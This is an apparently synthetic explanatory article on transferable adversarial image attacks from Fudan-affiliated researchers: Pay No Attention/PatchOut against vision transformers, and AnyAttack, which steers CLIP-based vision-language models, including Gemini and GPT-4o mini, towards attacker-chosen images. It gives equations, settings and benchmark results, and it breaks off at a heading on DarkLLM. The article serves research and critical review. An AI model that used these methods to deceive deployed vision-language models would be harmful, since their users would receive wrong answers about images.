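# Fudan Vision and Learning Lab's transferable adversarial attacks on vision transformers and CLIP

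## How adversarial images transfer between models, and who at Fudan studies them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In images, the alteration is a faint pattern of pixel changes, called a perturbation, that people usually don't notice. A classifier that labels the original photograph correctly may give the altered copy an unrelated label. Many perturbations also transfer, meaning that a pattern computed on one model causes errors in others, even those with a different design. This matters for security because an attacker can use a public model to prepare an attack on a private model they can't access.

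Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, with partners in Beijing, Hong Kong, Singapore, Australia and the United States, have published three attacks that rely on transfer between models. Pay No Attention with PatchOut (2022) targets transformer-based image classifiers. AnyAttack (2025) trains a network to produce perturbations that steer a model towards a chosen image, and X-Transfer (2025) computes one perturbation meant to work on every image. All three build on an older, fairly simple optimisation problem.

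### Raising the loss within a budget

A classifier's loss is a number that measures how badly its prediction fits the correct label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone, adjusts the image instead, and pushes the loss up. In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, by Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), the paper behind Pay No Attention and PatchOut, the task reads

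$$\max_{\delta}\; J(f(x+\delta),\,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ its true label, $f$ the model, $J$ the loss and $\delta$ the perturbation. The constraint says that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. With a budget of 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a pixel value of 100 can end up anywhere between 84 and 116. The limit applies to each value separately and not to the total, so the attacker is free to spend the full budget on every pixel in every colour channel.

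This version of the problem is untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the output in advance and lowers the loss for that output, which is harder because the model has to make one particular error.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2014, perturbs an image in a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows whether a small increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. It then adds $\epsilon$ to each pixel value where the gradient is positive and subtracts $\epsilon$ where it is negative. This would be the best perturbation if the loss were a linear function of the pixels.

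$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(f(x),y)\big)$$

The linear approximation also helps explain why such small changes have such a large effect. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Under the approximation, the loss rises by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients, so about 150,000 tiny increases add up and none cancel.

Real networks are not linear, and the gradient at the clean image becomes a poor guide as the image moves away from it. BIM, the basic iterative method (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), therefore takes many small steps. It recomputes the gradient after each one and clips the running perturbation back into the permitted range:

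$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(f(x+\delta_t),y))\big)$$

Wei and colleagues set the step size $\alpha$ in their own attack to the budget divided by the number of steps, so a budget of 16 over ten steps gives a step size of 1.6.

MI, the momentum iterative method, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2018, changes one thing about BIM. Instead of following the latest gradient, it follows a running sum of past gradients, each scaled to the same size:

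$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J}{\|\nabla_x J\|_1}$$

The step then uses the sign of $g_{t+1}$. The factor $\mu$ sets how much of the earlier gradients carries over. Directions that consistently raise the loss accumulate, while those that flip back and forth largely cancel out. Momentum also carries the search past poor local maxima, where every small move lowers the loss although much better perturbations exist further away.

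### Surrogates, overfitting and queries

Each of these methods needs the gradient, and computing it requires the model's weights. Researchers call having this access the white-box setting. A company that serves its model over the internet does not release the weights, so an outsider has to attack it as a black box. Attackers usually do this with a surrogate, an openly available model that ideally resembles the victim model. They run the whole optimisation on the surrogate, then send the finished image to the victim.

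An adversarial image optimised on one model, the surrogate, is not guaranteed to fool another. The optimisation follows the gradient of the surrogate's loss. Part of that gradient reflects features that many trained models rely on, such as the texture of a cat's fur. Another part reflects peculiarities of the surrogate's weights, and a perturbation that exploits those has no effect on other models. This is the same problem as overfitting in ordinary training, with the perturbation in the role of the trained parameters and the surrogate in the role of a training set with one example.

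On this account, a stronger optimiser could make transfer worse. Wei and colleagues repeat the standard claim, which goes back to the 2016 work on BIM, that BIM beats FGSM on the surrogate but transfers less well because it overfits. In their own tests on vision transformers, however, BIM transferred better. They took one image from each class of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and kept only images that every model classified correctly. They computed perturbations on four vision transformers and tested these on eight. The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of images that the victim misclassified, averaged over the surrogates. FGSM reached between 16% and 26% depending on the victim, and BIM between 20% and 35%, with BIM ahead on all eight. Iterating may still hurt transfer between older models.

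Momentum helped far more. MI reached between 41% and 58% on the eight victims, averaging about 49%, against 26% for BIM. The two methods differ only in the momentum term, so the large gap suggests that plain BIM often moves in directions that don't help outside the surrogate. Overfitting to the surrogate would produce this pattern, although the comparison with FGSM does not fit that explanation.

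Other remedies make the perturbation succeed under varied conditions. The attacker can randomly resize and pad, shift, or rescale the image at each step, so that patterns that depend on one exact alignment no longer work. The attacker can also use an ensemble of surrogates and optimise their average loss. This addresses overfitting most directly, but it requires a gradient for every surrogate at every step, so the computation grows with the size of the ensemble. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) start from this problem in *X-Transfer Attacks*.

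An attacker can also target a black-box model with a query attack, submitting many slightly different versions of an image and using the changes in the output to improve the perturbation. This requires no surrogate, and the attacker learns along the way whether the attack is working. Huang and colleagues nevertheless consider transfer attacks more practical, because query attacks require large numbers of costly and suspicious requests. Operators can look for such requests, and in 2024 researchers at Fudan introduced AdvQDet, a detector designed specifically for query attacks. It has little to detect when an attacker sends only one finished image.

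In the threat model of *AnyAttack*, by Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), the attacker knows neither the victim's architecture nor its weights and may not use its outputs to improve the image. The attack therefore takes few resources and attracts little notice, but the attacker cannot correct a perturbation that fails. This is why success rates for transfer attacks tend to be lower than white-box results, and a rate that would be disappointing in the white-box setting can be a serious finding here.

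### Vision transformers and CLIP

Most of the early work on transfer used convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass small local filters over the image and build up larger patterns layer by layer. The vision transformer (ViT), which dates from 2020, instead cuts the image into square patches and treats them as a sequence, much as a language model treats words. An image of $H$ by $W$ pixels with patches of side $P$ yields $N = HW/P^2$ patches. ViT-B/16, a common version, uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 image becomes 196 patches.

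Each patch becomes an embedding, a list of numbers by which the model represents it, and the embeddings form the rows of a matrix $Z$. Attention then relates the patches to one another. Three learned weight matrices turn every embedding into a query, a key and a value. The match between one patch's query and another patch's key determines how much the second contributes to the first, and the values hold the content that the model mixes together:

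$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{ZW^Q (ZW^K)^T}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad Z' = A\,(ZW^V)$$

Here $D_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Each row of $A$ sums to one, so the new representation of a patch is a weighted average of the values of all patches. Several such units, called heads, run in parallel in each block, and ViT-B/16 stacks 12 blocks.

An attacker's perturbation can alter the values, which determine what each patch contributes, or $A$, which determines which patches influence which others. Wei and colleagues argue that the effect of changing $A$ is highly specific to the individual model, and Pay No Attention ignores it when computing gradients. PatchOut exploits another feature of the architecture, the division of the image into patches. Wei and colleagues argue that ViTs need a special method because attacks designed for CNNs lose much of their strength when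 applied to ViTs unchanged.

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a training method that OpenAI introduced in 2021. A CLIP model has an image encoder and a text encoder, which map their inputs into the same embedding space. The image encoder can be a ViT or a CNN. Zhang and colleagues use a ViT with patches of 32 by 32 pixels as their main surrogate, and it represents each image by 512 numbers.

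The training data are pairs of images and captions from the web, with no human labelling. For a batch of $b$ pairs, the model computes the similarity of every image embedding $z^x$ to every text embedding $z^t$. Training raises the similarity of the $b$ true pairs relative to all the mismatched ones. The image half of the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{2b}\sum_{j=1}^{b} \log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_j^x, z_j^t)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{b}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_j^x, z_k^t)/\tau)}$$

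and the text half is the same expression with the roles of image and text exchanged. The temperature $\tau$, which the model learns, controls how sharply the loss separates near misses from the right answer. A trained CLIP model can classify pictures into categories nobody specified during training: a user writes a short description of each category and takes the one whose embedding lies closest to the image's.

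Since CLIP has no fixed list of labels, an attacker replaces the classification loss with a similarity between embeddings. An untargeted attack pushes the perturbed image's embedding away from that of the clean image. A targeted attack pulls it towards the embedding of any other picture or sentence the attacker chooses.

CLIP is a more consequential target than another classifier because its encoders are reused in other systems. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text together, and many VLMs answer in text. Developers often build a VLM by joining an existing image encoder to an existing language model. Huang and colleagues name Flamingo, LLaVA, BLIP2 and MiniGPT-4 as systems that use CLIP image encoders in this way. The language model receives only the encoder's output, not the picture. If a perturbation distorts that output, even a capable language model will base its answer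 on wrong information about the picture. An attacker who can distort the output of public CLIP encoders could therefore plausibly attack many products that have little else in common.

CLIP encoders differ in architecture, training data and sometimes the loss, and Huang and colleagues point out that any of these differences can weaken transfer. The four VLMs on their list also date from 2022 to 2024. This route works against later systems only to the extent that their image encoders still resemble the public ones.

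### The Fudan lab and the authors of the three papers

Yu-Gang Jiang founded the Fudan Vision and Learning Laboratory. The laboratory works on computer vision and machine learning, including video recognition, captioning and trustworthy machine learning, according to its *About Us* page. Jiang has been a professor at Fudan since 2011. He has also been a vice president of the university since December 2023, according to Fudan University's *姜育刚 JIANG, Yugang*.

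Two of the other researchers, associate professors Zuxuan Wu and Xingjun Ma, say on their homepages that they are members of the lab. Wu received his doctorate from the University of Maryland in 2020. Ma, who lists trustworthy AI as his main area, received his from the University of Melbourne, where he remains an honorary fellow. Jingjing Chen, an associate professor who works on robust AI, has a profile on the lab's website. Zhipeng Wei was a doctoral student of Chen and Jiang until June 2024, then became a postdoctoral researcher at the International Computer Science Institute, an affiliate of the University of California, Berkeley. Wei lists his doctorate under Fudan's School of Computer Science and does not mention the lab.

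The three papers differ a good deal in how far they are Fudan's work.

| Attack | Conference | First author | Corresponding authors | Fudan authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay No Attention with PatchOut | AAAI 2022 | Zhipeng Wei and Jingjing Chen, equal contribution (Fudan) | Zuxuan Wu and Yu-Gang Jiang (Fudan) | 4 of 6 |
| AnyAttack | CVPR 2025 | Jiaming Zhang (Hong Kong University of Science and Technology) | Xingjun Ma (Fudan) and Yige Li (Singapore Management University) | 2 of 8 |
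| X-Transfer | ICML 2025 | Hanxun Huang (University of Melbourne) | Yige Li (Singapore Management University) and Xingjun Ma (Fudan) | 1 of 5 |

Fudan led the 2022 paper, and its two outside authors, Micah Goldblum and Tom Goldstein, were at the University of Maryland. AnyAttack's second Fudan author is Yunhao Chen, and its other authors work in Hong Kong and at Beijing Jiaotong University. Ma is the only Fudan author on X-Transfer, and Huang, Sarah Erfani and James Bailey are at Melbourne.

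The laboratory's list of papers, *论文*, includes the 2022 paper but neither AnyAttack nor X-Transfer. The omission may mean little, because the list has no entries for ICML 2025. The list also shows that both collaborations are older than the attacks. In 2023, Ma published with Zhang on unlearnable data (images altered so that models cannot usefully train on them) and with Huang, Erfani and Bailey on backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model).

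The list also links the 2022 attack on classifiers to the later attacks on CLIP. Wei, Chen, Wu and Jiang transferred perturbations from image models to video models in 2022 and worked on targeted transfer in 2023. That same year, they published a transferable attack on language-image pre-training models, which include CLIP, with Yiqiang Lv and Kai Chen.

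## Attacks on vision transformers: ignoring attention gradients and perturbing random patches

An attention head outputs the product of the attention weights $A$ and the values $ZW^V$, and both factors depend on the image. If the patch embeddings $Z$ change by a small amount $dZ$, the product rule gives

$$dZ' = A\,(dZ\,W^V) + (dA)\,(ZW^V)$$

The value term, which contains $dZ\,W^V$, is the effect of changing what the patches contribute while the attention weights stay fixed. The attention term, which contains $dA$, is the effect of changing those weights. Pay No Attention (PNA), the method of Wei and colleagues, removes the attention term by treating $A$ as a constant when it computes gradients. The model still uses attention as usual to make predictions, so PNA changes only the direction in which the attacker moves the pixels.

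A head with a single number as input shows what the deletion does. Let its output be $a(z)\cdot 2z$, where $2z$ is the value and the attention weight $a(z)$ is the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. (A softmax over two scores is the sigmoid of their difference, so this resembles a head that weighs two patches.) The derivative is

$$2a(z) + 2z\,a(z)\,(1-a(z))$$

At $z = 1$ the value term is 1.46 and the attention term is 0.39, so PNA keeps about four fifths of the gradient. Both terms are positive, so an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient would take the same step with or without PNA. At $z = -2$ the value term is 0.24 and the attention term is −0.42. The full gradient is negative but PNA's version is positive, so using PNA moves the input in the opposite direction.

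An earlier attack, the skip gradient method (SGM), also alters only the gradient. Dongxian Wu, Xingjun Ma, James Bailey and others published it in 2020. Many networks contain skip connections, shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, so that $z_{i+1} = z_i + f(z_i)$. The gradient of such a block is $1 + f'(z_i)$, and SGM multiplies $f'$ by a factor below one to give the shortcut more weight. PNA uses a factor of zero, but only for the gradient through the attention weights.

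### Why dropping the attention term might help

Wei and colleagues justify PNA partly by claiming that attention patterns are specific to each model. They also argue that attention ties patches together, and that a perturbation is more fragile on another model when it needs many patches to work together. They ran two small experiments to check their assumptions before building the full attack. PNA does raise success rates on other models, but either explanation would account for this, so we can't tell from it which one is right.

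One of Wei and colleagues' baselines, IR, directly penalises interactions between parts of the perturbation. It should have done well if interactions were the main obstacle, but on four ordinary CNNs it averaged 14.5%, against 14.2% for plain BIM, the basic iterative method. This counts against the interaction account, although IR may not capture the interactions that matter inside a transformer. Another baseline disrupts the image regions that the surrogate relies on most, and it averaged only 2.5% on the same CNNs. Wei and colleagues attribute this to large differences in these regions from one ViT to another.

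Later evidence on which regions models rely on is mixed. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that support a prediction, to find the regions that ResNet-18, a CNN, relied on most in 1,000 ImageNet pictures. When they covered those regions with random noise, the accuracy of CNNs fell by up to 30%, and that of ViTs by less than 10%. CNNs and ViTs may therefore rely on different regions, or ViTs may be less affected by missing regions. Models of the same family shared many regions, which fits poorly with the claim that ViTs differ sharply among themselves. Grad-CAM maps are not attention weights, so these results don't directly test PNA's premise.

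An attacker can also improve transfer without discarding the attention gradients. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Restructure Embedded Patches*, randomly shuffled the patches before some of the attention layers, so that the surrogate's attention pattern varied from step to step. They computed perturbations on ViT-B/16 and tested them on nine other models. Shuffling raised the average success rate of the momentum attack (MI) from 20% to 36%. This suggests that attention gradients can be useful, but that transfer suffers when an attack follows one fixed attention pattern too closely.

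### PatchOut and the L2 term

PatchOut makes the perturbation work under varied conditions, in the same spirit as random resizing. At each of ten steps, it draws 130 of the 196 patches at random and adds the perturbation to those patches only. With an extra term that rewards size, the attack solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; J(f(x + M_t \odot \delta),\,y) + \lambda\,\|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

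where the mask $M_t$ is one on the patches drawn at step $t$ and zero elsewhere, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Each patch comes up 6.6 times on average. Any two patches appear together in only about 44% of the steps, so a pattern that depends on one particular pair gets little support.

Wei and colleagues tried seven subset sizes from 10 to 196 patches, and 130 worked best. Ten steps are not enough to build a strong perturbation when each step changes very few patches. With all 196, PatchOut is identical to BIM.

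The L2 norm $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so the extra term makes the perturbation larger overall. This matters more for PatchOut than for BIM, because each patch is drawn only 6.6 times on average. With a step size of 1.6, its pixels can then move at most 10.6 on average, although the budget allows 16. The L2 term also has a gradient in the undrawn patches, pointing away from zero. Since each update uses only the sign of the gradient, even this weak term would move those pixels a full step further.

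### The 2022 experiments

The main tests used four surrogates (ViT-B/16, PiT-B, CaiT-S-24 and Visformer-S) and a budget of 16. The victims were eight ViTs, four ordinary CNNs and three CNNs trained on adversarial examples to make them resistant (adversarial training). A surrogate never counted as its own victim. The attack success rate (ASR) is again the share of images that the victim misclassified.

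Wei and colleagues attacked 2,000 random images to measure how much each of the three parts contributes. They used ViT-B/16 as the only surrogate and BIM as the baseline.

| Parts used | ASR on ViTs | ASR on ordinary CNNs | ASR on robust CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.97% | 10.63% | 5.50% |
| PatchOut | 34.92% | 12.55% | 7.07% |
| L2 term | 37.79% | 16.55% | 10.00% |
| PNA | 42.47% | 18.75% | 10.97% |
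| PatchOut and L2 term | 48.82% | 24.55% | 14.67% |
| PNA and L2 term | 49.69% | 22.36% | 13.54% |
| All three | 59.15% | 36.23% | 23.87% |

On its own, PNA is the strongest of the three parts, followed by the L2 term and then PatchOut. But PatchOut adds more when combined with the L2 term. On ViTs it adds about 11 percentage points with the L2 term and 8 without it, and on ordinary CNNs it adds 8 points with the term and 2 without it. This is what one would expect if PatchOut alone leaves much of the perturbation budget unused. The table has no row for PNA and PatchOut together without the L2 term.

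Elsewhere in the paper, Wei and colleagues report 29.92% for a similar baseline on ViTs. The three-point discrepancy is small compared with the gain from 27% to 59%.

Averaged over all four surrogates, the difference from earlier attacks is smaller. The table includes MI and SGM, the two strongest baselines on ViTs and ordinary CNNs.

| Attack | ASR on ViTs | ASR on ordinary CNNs | ASR on robust CNNs |
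|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 49.10% | 35.63% | 21.53% |
| SGM | 52.28% | 31.73% | 15.64% |
| PNA, PatchOut and L2 term | 58.67% | 42.61% | 22.38% |

Wei and colleagues report improvements of 15.86% on ViTs, 27.68% on ordinary CNNs and 23.52% on robust CNNs. These are relative gains, not percentage points. On ViTs, their score of 58.67 is 19.5% higher than MI's and 12.2% higher than SGM's, and those two gains average 15.86%. The same calculation gives the published 23.52% for robust CNNs, but it gives 26.94% for ordinary CNNs, slightly less than the published figure.

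The attack beats the best baseline by 6.4 percentage points on ViTs, 7.0 on ordinary CNNs and less than one on robust CNNs. The relative gain of 23.52% on robust CNNs comes almost entirely from the comparison with SGM, a weak baseline on those models. Two other earlier attacks, based on shifting and rescaling the image, also scored higher than SGM there.

The new attack reached these results without momentum, so adding momentum can still improve it. Combined with MI, it scored 30.13% on robust CNNs, against 21.53% for MI alone. These two numbers may not be comparable, because the description of the test lists ViT-B/16 as the only surrogate, while the scores for MI alone equal the averages over all four surrogates.

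### How the attack ranks in 2026

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them on the same 1,000 images, with a perturbation budget of 16 and, for untargeted attacks, ten steps. They ran the attacks against eight ordinary models and five defences. PNA with PatchOut, computed on a ViT and combined with momentum, had an average success rate of 53.6%, eighth among the ten attacks designed for transformers.

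Adaptive Token Tuning (ATT), from 2024, averaged 63.9%. It refines both of the 2022 ideas. It scales the gradients in each layer and weakens those that pass through attention, and it uses the image's content to choose which patches to discard. LL2S, from 2025, reached 75.6% by randomly varying the surrogate's internals, for example by thinning out attention and permuting its heads. LL2S and the shuffling attack of Zhou and colleagues, which averaged 56.4%, both vary attention instead of removing it from the gradient.

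The averages cover all 13 models, including the surrogate, which is easy to fool. Without the surrogate, the average falls to 50.1% for PNA with PatchOut, 60.9% for ATT and 73.6% for LL2S, but the order stays the same. PNA with PatchOut fooled its own surrogate on 95.3% of the images, while most rival attacks reached 99% or more, so deleting the attention term apparently makes the attack slightly weaker in the white-box setting. Wang and colleagues do not list plain MI from the same ViT, so their results don't show how much PNA and PatchOut add to momentum.

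Of the five defences, AT is an adversarially trained model. Randomised smoothing (RS) classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. HGD, NRP and DiffPure try to clean the image before a model classifies it. For comparison, the last row of the table shows a weak attack, BIM computed on a ResNet-50, which is a CNN.

| Attack | AT | HGD | RS | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
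| PNA with PatchOut | 42.9% | 37.2% | 32.7% | 51.3% | 25.4% |
| ATT | 45.2% | 49.7% | 36.1% | 60.7% | 33.4% |
| LL2S | 44.5% | 70.7% | 40.8% | 75.2% | 57.4% |
| BIM from ResNet-50 | 39.7% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 42.3% | 8.7% |

Most of the successes behind the 42.9% figure are probably images that the model gets wrong without any attack, so the figure is very unlikely to mean that the attack defeats adversarial training nearly half the time. Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer as a success and give no error rate for the defended models on clean images. Plain BIM, which hardly transfers to other models, already scores 39.7% on the AT model. All the gradient-based attacks in the benchmark score between 39.7% and 49.7% on that model, even though their scores differ more elsewhere.

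The excess over BIM is only a rough guide to the real effect because the surrogates differ. For PNA with PatchOut, the excess is about 3 points on AT and 6.5 on RS, but 31 on HGD. HGD, which cleans the image, is therefore a much weaker defence against this attack than the raw scores for AT and HGD suggest.

### Self-universality, a targeted attack

PNA and PatchOut are untargeted, but in the same year the four Fudan authors turned to targeted transfer in *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2022). They computed a targeted perturbation for each of 1,000 images, added it to the other images, and counted how often the surrogate predicted the target class. Perturbations from a method known to transfer well also worked on more of the other images, which made them closer to universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs), single patterns meant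 to work on every image.

Optimising over many images would require extra data. Their attack, Self-Universality (SU), uses different regions of one image instead. At each step, it cuts out a random crop covering a tenth of the picture, enlarges it to full size and adds the same perturbation to the crop and to the whole image. It then minimises

$$J(f(x+\delta),\,y_t) + J(f(\hat{x}+\delta),\,y_t) - \lambda\,\cos\big(f_l(x+\delta),\,f_l(\hat{x}+\delta)\big)$$

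where $\hat{x}$ is the enlarged crop, $y_t$ the target class and $f_l$ the output of a middle layer. The cosine measures how similar the two sets of features are. If a crop of background and a picture of a whole dog produce similar features, those features must come mostly from the perturbation.

For SU, success means that the victim outputs the target class. With the standard cross-entropy loss, the average success rate over four surrogates rose from 9.8% to 10.9% when Wei and colleagues added the crops, and to 15.6% when they also added the similarity term. With a stronger loss called Logit, a budget of 16 and 300 steps, SU perturbations from ResNet-50 reached 75.5% on DenseNet-121, 66.9% on VGG-16 and 11.6% on Inception-v3, compared with 71.8%, 62.8% and 9.6% for Logit without SU. All the models were CNNs. The choice of surrogate mattered far more than the method, since no result from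 VGG-16 or Inception-v3 exceeded 17%.

In the 2026 benchmark, SU did much worse. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the same budget and number of steps, its targeted success rate was 100% on ResNet-50 itself but only 6.2% on VGG-16, 2.8% on Inception-v3 and 0.9% on the ViT. The average was 10.8% with the surrogate included and 3.4% without it. Wang and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the surrogate.

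Differences in setup probably explain part of the drop. The original tests combined SU with momentum, random resizing and a smoothed gradient, and their best results used the Logit loss. Wang and colleagues describe SU with cross-entropy, which originally scored 45.4% on VGG-16. They also recommend newer ResNet weights, which were trained with stronger data augmentation and are harder to attack. The Logit attack's success on VGG-16 also fell, from 62.8% to 22.8%. SU with cross-entropy, which was already behind Logit in the original tests, kept only about a seventh of its original score, while Logit kept more than a third. Targeted transfer from ResNet-50 is still possible in the benchmark, since an attack that learns which image transformations to combine reached 80.5% on VGG-16.

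The idea behind SU has held up better than the method. In *Enhancing the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2024) also sought self-universality from a single image, but through transformations, mainly simple rescaling. They report results comparable to methods that train on large amounts of extra data for every target class.

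## AnyAttack: a trained generator that steers a model towards any chosen image

In Self-Universality, the attacker must optimise a new perturbation for each image and target class. AnyAttack moves most of this work into a training phase. Zhang and colleagues trained a network that takes any picture as the target and produces a perturbation for it in a single pass. The attacker adds that perturbation to an unrelated picture, the carrier. If the carrier is a photograph of a dog and the target is a busy street, a successful attack makes a VLM describe the street instead of the dog.

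### Training without labels

AnyAttack uses two networks. The encoder $E$ is the image half of a CLIP model, ViT-B/32, and its weights stay frozen. It turns the target image $x$ into an embedding. The decoder $F$ turns that embedding into a perturbation the size of a picture. Zhang and colleagues add the perturbation to a random image $x_r$ and train the decoder so that

$$E\big(x_r + F(E(x))\big) \approx E(x)$$

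AnyAttack uses the embedding of the target image as the correct answer during training, so it needs no labels. Its generator can therefore learn from any set of images, whereas one trained on ImageNet's labels would learn only that dataset's 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues used LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images from the web, and ignored the captions.

The decoder never receives the carrier image, so it must produce a pattern that works on whatever picture the attacker adds it to. Each output is in effect a universal perturbation for one target.

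The training loss is contrastive, like CLIP's own:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_i^{adv}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(z_i \cdot z_j^{adv}/\tau)}$$

Here, $z_i$ is the embedding of target $i$, and $z_i^{adv}$ is the embedding of the random image that carries the perturbation for that target. Both have length one. The loss is low when each target matches the image with its own perturbation much better than images with perturbations for other targets. A decoder that pushed every image towards the same average embedding would have a high loss, because all pairs would be equally similar.

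The temperature $\tau$ plays the same role as in CLIP's loss. Suppose the true pair has a similarity of 0.9 and a mismatched pair has 0.5. At a temperature of 1, the true pair weighs only 1.5 times as much in the sum, but at 0.07 it weighs about 300 times as much. Zhang and colleagues start at 1, which makes the early task gentler, and lower the temperature exponentially to 0.07 over 10,000 steps, reaching 0.26 halfway through. This takes up only the first 2% of the 520,000-step training run.

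Each perturbation also has to work on several carriers at once. At every step, Zhang and colleagues make K = 5 copies of the batch, shuffle the images within each copy, and add the same perturbations to all five. The decoder runs once per target, but the loss covers up to five different carriers. With a batch of 600 images on each of three A100 GPUs, the full run processed about 940 million targets, equivalent to more than two passes through LAION-400M.

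### Fine-tuning and auxiliary models

After pre-training, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder for 20 epochs on smaller collections such as MSCOCO, which contains photographs of everyday scenes with human captions. They tried a cosine loss, intended for captioning and other general tasks, and a two-way loss, intended for retrieval. The cosine loss pulls each adversarial image towards its target. The two-way loss adds the contrastive loss in the reverse direction, so that each adversarial image must also match its own target more closely than the other targets in the batch.

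Some versions also use two auxiliary models during fine-tuning, so that the perturbation must work on three surrogates instead of one. The auxiliary models are a ViT-B/16 trained from scratch on ImageNet and EVA, a larger ViT-L/14 also trained on ImageNet. According to the October 2024 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues chose these models for their diversity, since models that differ more complement each other better.

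### Results on open models

The tests used a perturbation budget of 16, 1,000 target images per task and 1,000 ImageNet photographs as carriers. In the retrieval test, a CLIP model had to match adversarial images with the captions of their targets. Recall at 1, 5 or 10 is the percentage of searches in which a correct match appears among the top 1, 5 or 10 results. The table shows mean recall over these three cut-offs and both search directions (image to text and text to image).

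| Attack | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | 1.14 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| SU | 20.86 | 12.28 | 10.85 |
| SASD-WS | 19.67 | 15.22 | 14.64 |
| AnyAttack, two-way loss | 26.23 | 17.34 | 15.21 |
| AnyAttack, two-way loss, auxiliary models | 35.88 | 33.66 | 33.18 |

AttackVLM is an earlier targeted attack on VLMs, and SASD-WS attacks classifiers, using a surrogate first improved by further training. For each of the three baselines, the table gives the better of two variants. The column names follow the paper's results table, because the paper's discussion mislabels the second and third models as ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14.

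The full version of AnyAttack beats the best baseline by 15 to 19 points, but much of that lead comes from the auxiliary models. Without them, the lead shrinks to 5.4 points on ViT-B/16, 2.1 on ViT-L/14 and 0.6 on the 336-pixel model. On Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs, AnyAttack without auxiliary models still leads by 4 to 7 points. So part of the retrieval lead seems to come from the generator itself.

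On the other tasks, AnyAttack outperforms the competing attacks only when it uses the auxiliary models. In SNLI-VE, the victim model judges how a photograph relates to a sentence. The attack succeeds if the model, given the adversarial image and the target image's description, gives the answer that would be correct for the target image. AnyAttack reached 44.8% with the auxiliary models and 17.5% without them, compared with 24.8% for SASD-WS.

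The captioning results follow the same pattern. CIDEr measures how closely a caption's wording matches human-written captions, in this case those for the target image.

| Victim | SASD-WS | AnyAttack without auxiliary models | AnyAttack with auxiliary models |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 11.8 | 7.0 | 20.3 |
| BLIP2 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 13.3 |
| BLIP | 12.4 | 6.1 | 13.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 5.3 |

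Good captioning models score above 100 on real MSCOCO photographs, so even the best of these attacks usually produced captions with little of the target's wording. MiniGPT-4 also tends to write long answers, which lowers its scores. On BLIP2, SASD-WS scores higher than AnyAttack on BLEU-4, a measure of overlap in short word sequences (6.5 against 6.0), although Zhang and colleagues state that AnyAttack wins on every captioning metric.

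None of the baselines used the auxiliary models. AttackVLM and SU used only CLIP ViT-B/32, and SASD-WS used its own published surrogate. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the trained generator from the effect of the larger set of surrogates. A fair test would have used the same three surrogates for SU.

AnyAttack generated 1,000 adversarial images on one A100 in less time and with less memory than any of the baselines.

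### The first test on commercial models

Zhang and colleagues then attacked Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini through their public interfaces, using 100 MSCOCO images as targets. They gave each model an adversarial image and a text, and asked whether the text was highly relevant, partially relevant or not relevant to the image. Either of the first two answers counted as success. AnyAttack, with the cosine loss and auxiliary models, succeeded on 31% of the images with Gemini and 38% with GPT-4o mini.

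This criterion is lenient because the question already contains the text, so the model only has to find some connection, without describing the target unprompted. The published percentages also don't separate partial relevance from high relevance.

The main text reports no control with unaltered carrier images, which would show how often a model finds a connection by chance. The appendix of the October 2024 version also lacks one, but that version predates the 100-image test. As a rough substitute, the weak baselines suggest that chance matches were probably rare, since AttackVLM scored between 0% and 2% on the two models and SU scored 0% on Gemini. AnyAttack's lead over SASD-WS is large on Gemini (31% against 5%) but less certain on GPT-4o mini (38% against 28%), where the ten-image difference could be partly luck.

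Zhang and colleagues show only selected examples from the web interfaces of Claude Sonnet and Microsoft Copilot. These prove that the attack can work on both systems, but not how often it succeeds. On the project page, they write that AnyAttack can trick VLMs into "generating any specified output". However, the tests only check whether the response fits the target picture, which is a looser standard than making a model output one exact sentence.

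### DarkLLM: written instructions instead of a target image

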